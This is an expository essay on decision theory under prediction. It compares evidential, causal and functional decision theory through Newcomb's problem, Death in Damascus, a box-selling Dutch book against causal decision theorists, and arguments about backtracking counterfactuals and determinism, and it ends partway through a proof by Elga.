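# Counterfactuals and Subjunctive Dependence in Newcomb's Problem, Blackmail and Other Decisions Involving Predictors

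## Newcomb's problem and what a comparison of options holds fixed

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options, given what she believes and wants. In most versions, she compares the options by what would happen if she took each one. She will take only one, so she has to imagine these scenarios and decide which features of the world stay the same across them and which change. This is usually easy. When she considers whether to carry an umbrella, the weather stays the same and her chance of getting wet changes.

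It stops being easy when something has already responded to her way of deciding. A predictor may have forecast her choice, a twin may be reasoning exactly as she does in another room, or a blackmailer may have picked her because she seemed likely to pay. If she imagines choosing differently, should she imagine the forecast changing too? That is a question about counterfactuals, statements of what would be the case if something were otherwise. One answer relies on subjunctive dependence, a term from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). Two systems are subjunctively dependent when they compute the same function, as two calculators do when they work the same sum, so if one's output were different, the other's would be too.

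### The two boxes

The standard test case comes from William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in print in 1969, and people have argued about it ever since.

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice. If the forecast was one-boxing, the predictor put the million in box B; if it was two-boxing, she left box B empty. She has since gone away, and nothing the agent does now will move any money. The agent knows all this, and she knows that the predictor has been right 99% of the time. (The 99% is a later convenience. Nozick asked only for "enormous confidence" in the predictor.)

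| | Box B holds the million | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column to Nozick, who had reviewed readers' letters about the puzzle. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking two. Another five proposed some form of cheating, and the other 17 objected to the set-up. The letter writers were self-selected, so the ratio means little, but both answers clearly appeal to people.

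Nozick traced the pull of both choices to two ways of laying out the same four amounts. Under the headings used above, two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, which is the argument from dominance. The headings can also be "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. Neither row is better in both columns, so the choice depends on how often the predictor is right.

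### Expected utility

To choose between the layouts, the agent needs a rule for combining amounts with probabilities. The rule that nearly everyone in this debate accepts is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome, and here dollars can stand in for it. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

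EU(a) = Σ P(outcome o, in the hypothetical where a is done) × U(o)

with the sum running over all the possible outcomes o.

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows why the qualification in brackets is needed. In its example, a student notices that studying will spoil her fun whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it. Her mistake is to apply the same probability of passing to both options, which guarantees that not studying has the higher expected utility. Suppose that she passes with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't, and that the utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

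So the probabilities have to vary with the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* writes the weight as P(S if A), the probability of a state S if the agent performs act A. How this probability varies with the act depends on what "if" means, which the article treats as the open question.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same gap as a step in a procedure. The agent has a model of the world. For each option, she alters the model to picture how things would look if she took that option. She scores each picture and takes the option with the best score. Yudkowsky and Soares call the picture a hypothetical and compare it to notes on scratch paper. She builds it from her beliefs to evaluate an option, but it need not be a belief or describe another world that really exists. On this account, the rival theories share the utilities, the weighted sum and the instruction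 to pick the largest total. They differ only in how to construct the hypothetical, and hence in what the model must contain to support this. James Joyce, whose 1999 theorem covers the whole family, located the disagreement in "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

Differences in how much people value extra money do not seem to explain the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers. The political scientist William Riker proposed this explanation in a letter to Gardner's column, and Nozick replied that two people can agree on every ordinary gamble, which is how one measures the value of money to them, and still disagree about the boxes.

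### Two kinds of "if"

Ordinary English already has two ways of supposing that something happened. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a woman who must pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill, and cannot have both. Consider two remarks about her:

- If she took the $1 bill, she had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 bills.
- If she had taken the $1 bill, she would have been $99 poorer.

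Both remarks are sensible. The first is an indicative conditional. The speaker adds "she took the $1 bill" to everything else he believes and then adjusts those beliefs as little as he can to make them fit together. He believes that she is no fool, so he infers a reason. The second is a subjunctive conditional. Here, on the account in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the speaker imagines a world that closely resembles ours up to the time of the choice, departs from it just enough for her hand to go to the other bill, and then runs on according to the usual laws. No stranger appears in that world, because there was none in ours. (Whether the past must always stay put in this way is itself a matter of dispute.)

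Probability theory handles the indicative kind with conditional probability. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which anyone who has a probability for each combination of events can compute. There is no such formula for the subjunctive kind. What would happen if A were true depends on the laws of nature and on particular facts, which a list of probabilities does not contain, so the agent needs a model with more structure.

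### Conditioning and intervention

A causal network supplies some of that structure. It consists of variables, arrows between them and a probability distribution for each variable given the variables whose arrows point into it. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y relative to the other variables in the network, and the absence of an arrow means that X has no direct influence on Y.

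The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes a three-variable example from Richard Jeffrey. When the air pressure in a region drops, the barometer falls, and soon afterwards a storm comes. Pressure causes both, and neither of the two causes the other:

barometer ← pressure → storm

The numbers in this example come from another entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), which works through a network of the same shape about bananas and migraines. Suppose pressure is low on 200 days out of 1,000. On a low-pressure day, the barometer falls with probability 0.9 and a storm comes with probability 0.9. On any other day, each has probability 0.1. Once the pressure is known, the barometer gives no further information about the storm.

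Now suppose someone sees that the barometer has fallen. It falls on 180 of the low-pressure days and 80 of the other days, 260 in all. Storms come on 162 of those 180 days and 8 of those 80, so the probability of a storm given the reading is 170/260, or about 65%. If the barometer has not fallen, the same reasoning gives 90/740, or about 12%. This is called conditioning, which means keeping only the cases that fit the observation and counting the storms among them. Although the arrow runs from pressure to barometer, the reading changes the probability that the pressure is low, and therefore the probability of a storm.

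Suppose instead that someone forces the needle down with a screwdriver. The needle's position no longer depends on the pressure, so the chance of a storm stays at 26%, as it would if he had forced the needle up. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value, deleting the arrows that point into it, and updating only what lies downstream. Judea Pearl, who did much to develop the method, writes it as do(barometer = fallen) to distinguish it from observing a fallen barometer.

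The algebra is short. The network gives the probability of any full combination as a product:

P(pressure, barometer, storm) = P(pressure) × P(barometer | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

Conditioning on a reading keeps all three factors and rescales their product. Intervening on the barometer replaces the middle factor with the chosen value and leaves the other two alone. If someone could lower the pressure itself, conditioning and intervening would both give a storm probability of 0.9, because the network has no arrow into pressure for the intervention to cut.

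### The boxes by conditioning

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The disposition the agent had when the predictor studied her led to the forecast, and it also leads to her act. Her act corresponds to the barometer, and the forecast corresponds to the storm.

Suppose that she treats her own act as a reading and conditions on it. Given that she one-boxes, box B holds the million with probability 0.99. Given that she two-boxes, it does so with probability 0.01. Hence:

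EU(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EU(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares give the first figure as $999,000 at one point. This is a slip, because they use the same probability of 0.99 and give the correct $990,000 a few pages later.

The result holds even if the predictor is much less accurate. If her accuracy is p, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,001,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000 × p, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × p. One-boxing is ahead when $2,000,000 × p exceeds $1,001,000, or when p is above 0.5005. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation and saw no further problem.

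| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

On this calculation, one-boxing is favored even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin, because the million is so much larger than the $1,000. One-boxing gives up a sure $1,000, so it has the higher expected payoff if it goes with a rise of more than 0.1 percentage points in the probability of the million. At an accuracy of 50.05%, the rise is exactly 0.1 points, from 49.95% to 50.05%, so any higher accuracy favors one-boxing.

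The threshold assumes that utility is proportional to money, as Nozick pointed out. It can stay close to 50% without this assumption. If a million dollars were worth only a hundred times as much to the agent as a thousand, and an extra thousand on top of the million were worth nothing, the threshold would be about 50.25%.

A more serious assumption is that a predictor who is "right 99% of the time" is 99% accurate about one-boxers and 99% accurate about two-boxers. The calculation needs both, and the overall rate doesn't guarantee them. Suppose 99 people in 100 one-box and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. She is right 99% of the time, but box B is always full, so even an agent who conditions on their own act should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares build the assumption into their model, where the chance of an error is the same whichever option the agent takes.

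Conditioning on an act also requires giving it a nonzero probability, because the formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of the act. An agent who is already certain that she will not two-box therefore cannot compute what two-boxing is worth. The figures above apply to an agent who gives each option at least some chance.

### Three theories

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility conditional on her taking it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the option whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, which in a network means intervening on her act. Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, she should choose the output of her decision function that has the best results, taking into account everything that depends on that output. Her decision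 function is the mapping from beliefs, goals and observations to an action that her deliberation computes.

The three theories agree on most choices. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, they agree when the agent's act causes everything that varies with it, apart from the decision function itself. The student's exam meets this condition if studying itself raises her chance of passing. Newcomb's problem does not, because the forecast varies with the act but is not caused by it. An EDT agent lets the forecast vary with her act and gets the two figures above. An FDT agent gets the same figures through the function that the predictor modelled. A CDT agent cuts the arrow from her disposition to her act, so both of her hypotheticals contain the same chance of a full box B, and she takes both boxes.

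## Supposing a different act while the prediction stays fixed

Causal decision theorists have two main ways to build hypotheticals in which the prediction stays the same whatever the agent does. They first used ordinary subjunctive conditionals, and later used causal networks.

### Causal hypotheticals

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, begin with something a person would naturally ask about each of her options: what would happen if I did this? The answers have the form "if I were to do a, then o would happen", where a is an act and o is an outcome. She often doesn't know which of these conditionals are true, so she gives each one a probability. The expected utility of an act is then

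EU(a) = Σ P(if I were to do a, o would happen) × U(o)

EDT uses the probability of o given a instead. This can differ from the probability the agent gives to the whole conditional "if I were to do a, o would result". For example, "if I were to take only box B, I would get $1,000,000" is true exactly when box B is full, since taking one box would not change what is inside. Its probability is therefore the probability that the box is full, whatever one-boxing might indicate about the prediction.

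This relies on a reading of "if" that keeps the past as it was. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether English subjunctives always work that way, but grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they need.

The formula also requires that there be a fact about what each act would lead to. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a terrible bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false and get probability zero, so the bet's expected utility is zero and the formula would permit her to take it. David Lewis avoided this by putting chances into the conditionals, as in "if I took the bet, I would have a 50% chance of losing $100". Newcomb's problem doesn't need this repair, because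 the contents of the box settle what each choice would pay.

Pearl's version uses a network in which the agent's disposition leads to both her act and the forecast. The forecast determines the contents of box B, and the act and the contents determine the payoff. The agent intervenes on her act, which affects only the payoff, so she calculates the payoff from the new act and the old contents.

Both versions give the same hypotheticals here, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) treats the probability of the conditional and the probability after the intervention as the same quantity. The network has the advantage of showing exactly what stays fixed.

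Now let p be the probability that box B is full. Then:

EU(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000

EU(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p, so the agent doesn't need to know p to choose. She may still estimate p, and her estimate depends on what she expects to do. If she is sure that she will two-box and the predictor is 99% accurate, p is 0.01, so one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she is sure that she will one-box, p is 0.99, and the values are $990,000 and $991,000. She would much rather be in the second position, but in either position she thinks that one-boxing would get her $1,000 less than two-boxing.

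EDT also values two-boxing at $11,000. The theories differ on the value of one-boxing, which is $990,000 if she conditions on one-boxing and $10,000 if she intervenes while expecting to two-box.

### The dominance argument

The fact that p drops out suggests an argument for two-boxing that uses no probabilities at all:

1. Box B already holds either $1,000,000 or nothing.
2. Nothing the agent does now will affect which of these it holds.
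3. If it holds the million, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000.
4. If it is empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing.
5. If one option pays more than another in every state of the world, and the choice does not affect the state, a rational agent will not take the option that pays less.
6. So a rational agent will not take only box B.

Nobody disputes premises 1, 3 or 4, which are part of the puzzle's setup. Premise 2 is true if "affect" means "cause". The argument then needs premise 5 to be true in the same sense, which one-boxers deny.

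Premise 5 needs a restriction of this kind, because without one the student with the exam could use the same argument to justify not studying. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the textbook that example comes from, distinguishes two restrictions that would block her argument. The causal restriction requires that the act not cause the state, and the probabilistic restriction requires that the state be equally probable whichever act the agent chooses. Studying violates both. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box satisfy the causal restriction but not the probabilistic one. A one-boxer can therefore agree that she has no causal influence on the money and still reject the argument, because she thinks premise 5 holds only under the probabilistic restriction.

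The textbook supports the causal restriction with an argument about a friend who helped to fill the boxes. The friend knows what is in box B and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the agent. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent trusts her and knows what the signal will be, so the agent can follow the advice without looking, even if no such friend exists. I find it useful to read this as an appeal to what Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, calls Could-Have-Done-Better, the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that it would make you worse off than some alternative you can identify.

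Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the argument depends entirely on what "would" means. The causal theorist asks what the agent would have got with a different act and the same forecast. They think that, when the predictor models her well, this is like asking what would happen if a working calculator showed 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remained 7336. They hold that each way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance. If the agent conditions on her act, an act "dominates" when its conditional expected utility is higher. If she varies the output of her decision function, an act dominates when switching to it, and changing everything that depends on the output, is sometimes better and never worse. So an appeal to dominance can't settle which hypotheticals to use.

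The conclusion seems right, but the three notions are less alike than this suggests. Higher conditional expected utility compares averages, so calling it dominance stretches the word. Varying the decision function makes one-boxing better in every case only if the predictor is perfect. If the predictor is 99% accurate, two-boxing still pays $1,001,000 in the cases where the predictor errs, and one-boxing pays nothing. Only the causal theorist has an option that pays more in every column, but she lacks a neutral reason for using those columns.

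### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent makes the same choice whatever she expects herself to do. Gibbard and Harper found a case where her choice does depend on that expectation, in an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting for him there.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down the city where he will look, based on a perfect prediction of where she will be. If they are in the same city, she dies. She values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs her $1,000.

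| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Neither row is better in both columns, so her choice depends on q, her probability that Death will be in Damascus:

EU(staying) = (1 − q) × $1,000,000

EU(fleeing) = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Suppose she is 90% confident that she will stay. Death predicts perfectly, so q is also 0.9. Staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing is worth $899,000, so she decides to flee. But now she expects to flee, which means that Death is probably in Aleppo. At q = 0.1, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing only $99,000, so she decides to stay. That decision again gives her a reason to flee, and the cycle repeats.

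An agent who conditions on her act doesn't have this trouble. She expects to die whether she stays or flees, and fleeing also costs $1,000, so she stays. An FDT agent stays too, because she supposes that if she had decided differently, the entry in Death's book would have been different.

Causal theorists have responded to the instability with ratification. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent is certain that she will choose it. Two-boxing is ratifiable, but neither staying nor fleeing is, so Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius used Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation to look for a stable state of belief instead.

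Levinstein and Soares describe Joyce's account step by step. The agent begins unsure of what she will do and calculates the value of each option. The result is itself evidence. She takes herself to be rational, so if fleeing looks better, she should become more confident that she will flee, and therefore more confident that Death will be in Aleppo. She then recalculates with her new beliefs. As long as she adjusts gradually and doesn't leap to certainty, she ends up where the options are equally good:

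(1 − q) × $1,000,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so q = 0.5005

At this point she is 50.05% confident that she will stay and that Death will be in Damascus, and both options are worth $499,500. Joyce holds that she may then do either. According to Levinstein and Soares, Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what she should believe about her choice, not which act is rational. They object that a decision theory ought to guide action.

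She could also let a mental coin decide, with a 50.05% chance of staying. Death is a perfect predictor, so he also foresees how the coin will land. She therefore always dies, and almost half the time she also pays for the journey.

Ratification stops her from endlessly changing her mind, but she still acts on a figure of $499,500 for each option even though she knows that she will end up with nothing or less.

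### A coin that Death cannot predict

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher and critic of CDT, devised a case in 2014 in which this mismatch harms the agent. Before the agent decides, someone offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1. If she buys it, she will stay on heads and flee on tails. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin, but he can only guess how it will land. Buying it therefore raises her chance of survival from zero to 50%.

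With the amounts above, the coin gives her half of $1,000,000, minus half the $1,000 cost of the journey and the full $1 price. This comes to $499,499, whatever the value of q.

Now compare the options without the coin. Whatever q is, the values of staying and fleeing add up to $999,000, so the better of them is worth at least $499,500. A CDT agent therefore turns the coin down. At the equilibrium, she does so over exactly one dollar. (Yudkowsky and Soares put the equilibrium value at $500,500, which leaves out the cost of the journey. The verdict is the same.)

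She values the coin correctly, and an EDT agent would calculate the same number. Her mistake, if she makes one, is in how she values going without it. She knows that Death will be wherever she goes, but in each of her hypotheticals he has a fixed chance of being in the other city. A causal theorist can insist that those hypotheticals are true, and that when she dies in Damascus, she would have lived if she had gone to Aleppo. Levinstein and Soares accept that this follows on the causal reading, but they doubt that even a committed causal theorist would turn down the coin.

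They also describe a case in which no option is ratifiable. The agent now values survival at $1,000 and can travel to Aleppo for free. She can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets a conversation with the gods that is worth $1,501 to her. After the cost of the climb, dying on Olympus is worth $500 to her and surviving there is worth −$1.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
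|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Olympus pays less than either city in every column, so any theory that includes causal dominance rules it out. Yet she knows that Death will be wherever she goes, and that she will therefore get $500 on the mountain and nothing in either city. This probably won't persuade a convinced two-boxer, who has already rejected one-boxing because it pays less in every column, even though nearly everyone who one-boxes gets more. The random coin is harder for a two-boxer to dismiss, because buying it pays more than staying if Death is in Damascus and more than fleeing if he is in Aleppo.

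### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

A causal theorist can say that an agent who follows her theory does badly in these cases only because the predictor gave the agent bad options. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case where that excuse fails because the agent could simply keep her money.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both parties believe that her prediction is 75% accurate, and the buyer has no way to randomise that the seller cannot predict.

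A CDT buyer reasons as follows. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 holds money unless she predicted box 1, so it is full with probability p₀ + p₂. Box 2 is full with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, because the three probabilities sum to 1. At least one box is therefore full with probability 0.5 or more, and buying it has a causal expected value of at least

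0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So he buys a box. But whichever one he buys, the seller predicted that purchase with probability 0.75 and left the box empty. On average he gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

He agrees with this second calculation as soon as he has paid, because his purchase is evidence about the prediction. He now thinks his box is worth 75 cents. EDT and FDT agents do the second calculation before deciding, so they keep their dollar.

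The seller doesn't need to be very good at predicting. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still sees a causal value of at least 5 cents, but he loses 5.5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. He can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes, and he knows he will buy one on Tuesday. He can only predict that purchase, and he expects to lose 25 cents on it. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An arrangement that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

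This also challenges the principle behind two-boxing. Schwarz reports Ahmed's argument that whatever supports Could-Have-Done-Better for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. The buyer on Monday knows of a sequence that would leave him 20 cents better off.

### How causal theorists can reply

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a causal theorist's possible defences, including the claim that no one could predict the buyer. But any accuracy above a coin flip is enough to exploit him, and people are bad at being unpredictable. By October 2020, one online rock-paper-scissors bot had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against humans and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

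If the buyer has a truly random coin, using it to choose a box would earn him 50 cents on average. But under CDT, tossing the coin is never strictly better than buying the box he thinks more likely to be full, so some CDT buyers won't toss it. The seller can also watch for a toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing would then cause a loss, so the buyer goes back to choosing a box predictably.

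Another defence is that paying the 20 cents is reasonable. Causal theorists already hold that an agent should pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the predictor studies her, but should two-box afterwards. What she should do changes because she loses causal control over the money once the predictor has studied her. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer loses no such control between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday, before either decision. The defence also would not help with the original offer, where the buyer makes only one choice.

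That leaves changing the theory. One change is to require a ratifiable option, but without randomisation the buyer has none. If he is certain that he will take one box, the other looks better, and if he is certain that he will take neither, both look full. The theory could instead have him follow the policy he would have committed to at the start. He would then refuse to pay on Monday, but he would still buy a box when the seller makes only the single offer.

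It is also unclear when "the start" is. If it is the agent's first decision, an unrelated earlier choice can change whether she should one-box, which few causal theorists would want. Suppose that she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. She should one-box, because on Thursday a commitment could still have influenced the scan. Without the choice about the peppermint, her first decision would come after the scan, and she should two-box.

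The most promising repair drops the assumption that the buyer assigns a single probability to each box being empty. He might consider several probability distributions, one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box then looks like a bad purchase, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing on every distribution.

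The same rule would lead the agent in Damascus to buy the random coin if she has no free coin to toss instead. The random coin is worth $499,499 wherever Death is, while staying and fleeing each look terrible under some probability distribution over Death's location. If she also had a free coin that Death can predict, the rule would no longer lead her to buy the random one, because the causal calculation makes the free coin worth a dollar more wherever Death is.

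The repair conflicts with some philosophers' view that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets. The seller's boxes are such bets, because whenever one is empty, the other is full. An agent with a single probability distribution automatically accepts at least one, which is how the seller makes her money.

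## Counterfactuals in which the past differs

CDT holds the predictor's forecast fixed when it compares the agent's possible acts. A one-boxer can dispute this. Suppose a two-boxer opens box B, finds it empty and says, "If I had taken only box B, there would have been a million in it." If this is true in the sense of "if" that matters for choice, then CDT assigned the wrong value to one-boxing.

### Two readings of the same sentence

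On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, her remark is false. For Lewis, "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true if Y happens in the possible world most like ours in which X happens. By his standard measure of similarity, that world shares our past until shortly before X, as in the example of the two bills. It then diverges through a small "miracle", an event that breaks our laws of nature. The predictor set up the boxes well before the miracle, so box B is still empty in that world.

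People also use counterfactuals that change the past. Suppose Anna takes an umbrella only when the forecast is for rain. Today's forecast was for sun, so she left her umbrella at home, and the day stayed dry. We can say that if she had taken it, she would have carried it around for nothing, but we can also say that if she had taken it, the forecast would have been for rain. The second statement is a backtracking counterfactual, which says that an earlier event would have been different if a later one had been. It assumes that Anna would still have followed her habit, so the forecast must have been different.

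Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, applied such a reading to the boxes. It holds fixed that the prediction is correct, so if the agent had taken only box B, the million would have been there. Horgan accepts that her act does not cause the contents. But he thinks the contents depend on her act in another way, which matters at least as much as causal dependence. In his view, it clearly takes precedence in the limiting case where she is certain that the prediction is correct, and so can deduce what is in the box from what she does.

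The standard reading has an awkward consequence when the predictor never errs. It keeps the same forecast whichever act the agent considers, so, as *Two-boxing is irrational* points out, either "if I one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it" or "if I two-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it" is false. When the agent considers one of the two acts, she therefore has to suppose an error that she is certain never happens. A two-boxer can reply that a predictor who never in fact errs might still have erred if someone had acted differently.

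### Why English does not decide the matter

Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that if box B is empty and nothing the agent does can change that, the natural answer to "what would she get if she took only box B?" is an empty box. He agrees with Horgan that the backtracking reading can become available when the predictor is highly reliable, but he thinks the standard reading remains available too, and is much more salient when the predictor is less reliable. He adds that the long-run winnings of one-boxers are no evidence about what an English sentence means, and he advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about such sentences.

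The same point works against the two-boxer. If English speakers prefer the standard reading, that is a fact about the word "would", and it doesn't settle how the agent should choose. She could invent a separate word for each reading and would still have to decide which reading to use in her formula for expected utility.

Philosophers also disagree about whether backtracking counterfactuals would settle the choice even if they were true. John Martin Fischer argued that a two-boxer can accept them and keep the dominance argument. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argued that she cannot. If he is right, a two-boxer has to reject the backtracking counterfactuals or deny that they should guide her.

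### A prediction that would still have been right

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) presents a decision theory in which the forecast varies with the act. It uses subjunctive conditionals, as Gibbard and Harper did, but drops their assumption that whatever the agent does not cause would have been the same if the agent had acted differently. Fourny follows Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who distinguished causal independence from counterfactual independence. Entangled particles illustrate the distinction. If the measurement on one particle had been different, the measurement on the other would have been different too, although neither causes the other.

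With a perfect predictor, the agent holds fixed that the forecast matches the act:

P(if I took one box, box B would be full) = 1, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000

P(if I took both boxes, box B would be full) = 0, so two-boxing is worth $1,000

EDT gives the same figures, but it gets them by conditioning, which only covers worlds that the agent thinks might be actual. Fourny's agent can also consider a world that she knows is not actual, so she can say what two-boxing would have paid even if she is certain that she will one-box. Conditioning on two-boxing would then mean dividing by zero, because she gives it a probability of zero.

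Fourny extends the idea to games in which the players predict each other. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome where no player would gain by changing her own choice while the others keep theirs, so it relies on the causal theorist's way of holding things fixed. In this game from his paper, each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
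| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Centre | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives the row player 5 and the column player 6. Fourny instead eliminates every outcome that gives a player less than she could have guaranteed, then repeats the test on what remains. The row player can guarantee 5 by playing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee 3 by playing Right. Three outcomes survive: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Among these, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, which leaves only Top and Left, where both players do better than at the Nash equilibrium. The row player would get 7 by switching to Bottom, but on Fourny's account the column player would have foreseen the switch and would not have played Left. In some games, the procedure eliminates every outcome, leaving no solution.

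### When the laws and the past fix the act

If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any one time entail everything that happens, including the agent's act. She therefore cannot suppose a different act while keeping both the laws and the whole past. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) takes an example from Cian Dorr. If someone who did not blink a moment ago had blinked, would the past have been different, or the laws? Both answers sound strange. Lewis's appeal to a small miracle amounts to answering that the laws would have been different.

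Ahmed turned this into a bet in 2014. In his "Betting on the Past", Bob has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it, and the agent must take one of two bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now. Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, and she has no causal influence on the past, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she is certain of determinism, she knows that P will be false if she takes Bet 1 and true if she takes Bet 2. By following CDT, she therefore chooses a sure loss of $1 over a sure gain of $1. Ahmed thinks she should see herself as choosing between worlds that differ in their past as well as their future. The past differences are usually microscopic and matter to nobody, but here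 her payoff depends on them.

A causal theorist might simply let the past vary. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows what that costs, using two problems with the same agent and the same beliefs. Let D be a deterministic theory of the laws that she thinks is more likely true than false. She can raise her hand or keep it down. In "Betting on the laws", raising it endorses D, keeping it down denies D, and she cares only about being right:

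| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | 1 | 0 |
| Keep it down | 0 | 1 |

In "Newcomb on the past", she cares about H, the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. M is a large prize and T a small one:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

It seems obvious that she should endorse D in the first problem. A causal theorist will also want her to keep her hand down in the second, because that pays T more in each column. Elga proves that no theory can give both verdicts if it weights outcomes by their probability on the supposition that she performs the act. His proof covers the main versions of CDT, as well as EDT, whose defenders willingly give up the second verdict.

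The proof needs only two facts about the set-up. If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true. If H is true and she keeps her hand down, D must be false. Now suppose a theory tells her to keep her hand down in the second problem however small T is compared with M. It must then make H at least as probable on the supposition that she keeps it down as on the supposition that she raises it. Put together, this gives:

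P(D if raised) ≤ P(H if raised) ≤ P(H if down) ≤ P(not D if down)

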